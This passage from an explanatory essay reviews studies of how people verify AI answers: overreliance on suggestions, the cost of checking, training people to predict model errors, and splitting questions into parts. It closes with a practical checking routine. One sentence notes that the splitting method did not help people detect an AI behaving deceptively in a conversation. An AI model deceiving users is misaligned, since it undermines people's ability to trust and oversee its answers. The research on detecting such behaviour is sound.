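Participants couldn't check some answers, such as the names of cities, from the page alone. Other tasks, such as editing a conference schedule, included the original text in the question, but the study found no safe range for those either. Having the source is evidently not enough if the user still has to go through it line by line.

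Potts and Sudhof found that visible failures in WildChat, a dataset of real conversations, were especially associated with software development. A programmer can run the code and see it fail, while someone who asks for a summary gets no such signal. Programmers may also be more willing to complain.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) studied how people use a model's suggestions. This is a different team from the one that trained the hallucination detector. On questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy on the 122 test questions rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%.

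The gain came mostly from questions the model got right, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. On questions it got wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which wasn't statistically significant. People took good suggestions without becoming clearly better at rejecting bad ones. Xu and colleagues describe this result as overreliance, which is a little strong, because the suggestions didn't make people less accurate on the questions the model got wrong.

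The team's review of individual responses explains part of this. Suggestions helped when they reduced the work of checking, for example by giving people a specific claim to look for in a long text. But on tedious tasks, some participants used the suggestion to avoid checking altogether. They also tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was right. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar among people who evaluated chatbot answers over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted well-written wrong answers as credible.

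Skipping a check can also be reasonable. Suppose a model gets a simple part of the task wrong in 2% of its answers, and each answer takes three minutes to check. A user who checks everything spends 150 minutes, on average, for each error found. That is worthwhile for a report used to decide on a large purchase, but not for a list of films to watch. As models improve, each error takes longer to find, so users have more reason to stop checking.

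### What helps

Developers can make a model's wording match its confidence. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect by reanalyzing only the cases in their second experiment where an explanation happened to sound as sure as the model was. In those cases, people's confidence was closer to the model's accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate. Matched wording also can't help when the model is confidently wrong, as it often is on the car wash question.

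Another approach is to teach people where a model tends to fail. Mozannar and colleagues tried this in 2023, but it didn't improve the accuracy of people who answered questions with a language model's help. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) repeated that study but measured whether people could predict when the model would be wrong. Twenty participants decided whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions. They then learned descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and went through the same questions again.

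Eighteen of the 20 participants improved, and the average gain was large and statistically significant. But the study had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the questions twice. It also drew its participants from doctoral students in language technology and their friends, whom the team recruited after most responses in a small online pilot proved unusable.

The training also backfired on some subjects. The table shows how often participants correctly predicted whether the model would fail:

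| Subject | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

When people got worse, they seem to have applied a description to questions it didn't fit. Someone who learns that models are bad at counting letters might similarly distrust a correct word count and still accept the advice to walk.

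Training of this kind may also become less useful as models improve. Stringham and colleagues consider a pattern worth teaching if the model gives at least one wrong answer of that type for every two right ones. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo had five such patterns, accounting for 37.6% of its errors, while the newer GPT-4o had one, accounting for 11.2%. The leading models of late 2026 miss only a few percent of easy questions, so they may have few patterns frequent enough to teach. The study also measured only prediction, so it is unclear whether the training helps people catch a mistake in an answer they are reading.

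Dividing the work into smaller questions has had mixed results. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split each question into parts and give people the parts where its confidence was lowest. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts but fell by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions. Both figures are very rough because each comes from at most 30 questions. The method didn't help people detect deception, because the smaller questions were about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and not about whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously.

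What the checker looks for also matters. Park and colleagues used models as checkers, which found 31% of the omissions when asked about errors in general and 90% when asked specifically about omissions. With the specific question, the models also wrongly flagged half of the sound explanations. Nobody has shown that people respond in the same way, but looking for missing items takes a reader very little effort, and a false alarm takes only a moment to dismiss.

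These findings suggest a short routine for a user who has an answer and a few minutes:

1. **Decide how much a mistake would cost.** Use this to decide how long to spend, and ignore how easy the task looks or how well the model did on something harder.
2. **List what the answer needs before reading it.** Include each stated requirement and anything that must be true for the plan to work.
3. **Find the recommendation and compare it with the list.** Leave the explanation until afterward, because it can raise confidence without making errors easier to see.
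4. **Look for what is missing.** Go through the list item by item and point to the place where the answer deals with each one.
5. **Compare the most important facts with the source.** If there is no source or no time, treat those facts as unchecked, however sure the model sounds.

No study has tested this routine as a whole, and the evidence for each step comes from somewhat different tasks. But the routine takes little time. For the supplier report, finding the missing warranty period takes about a minute, and comparing the figures with the brochures takes a few more. For the car wash, the list has one item, a car at the car wash, and the advice to walk fails at step 3.
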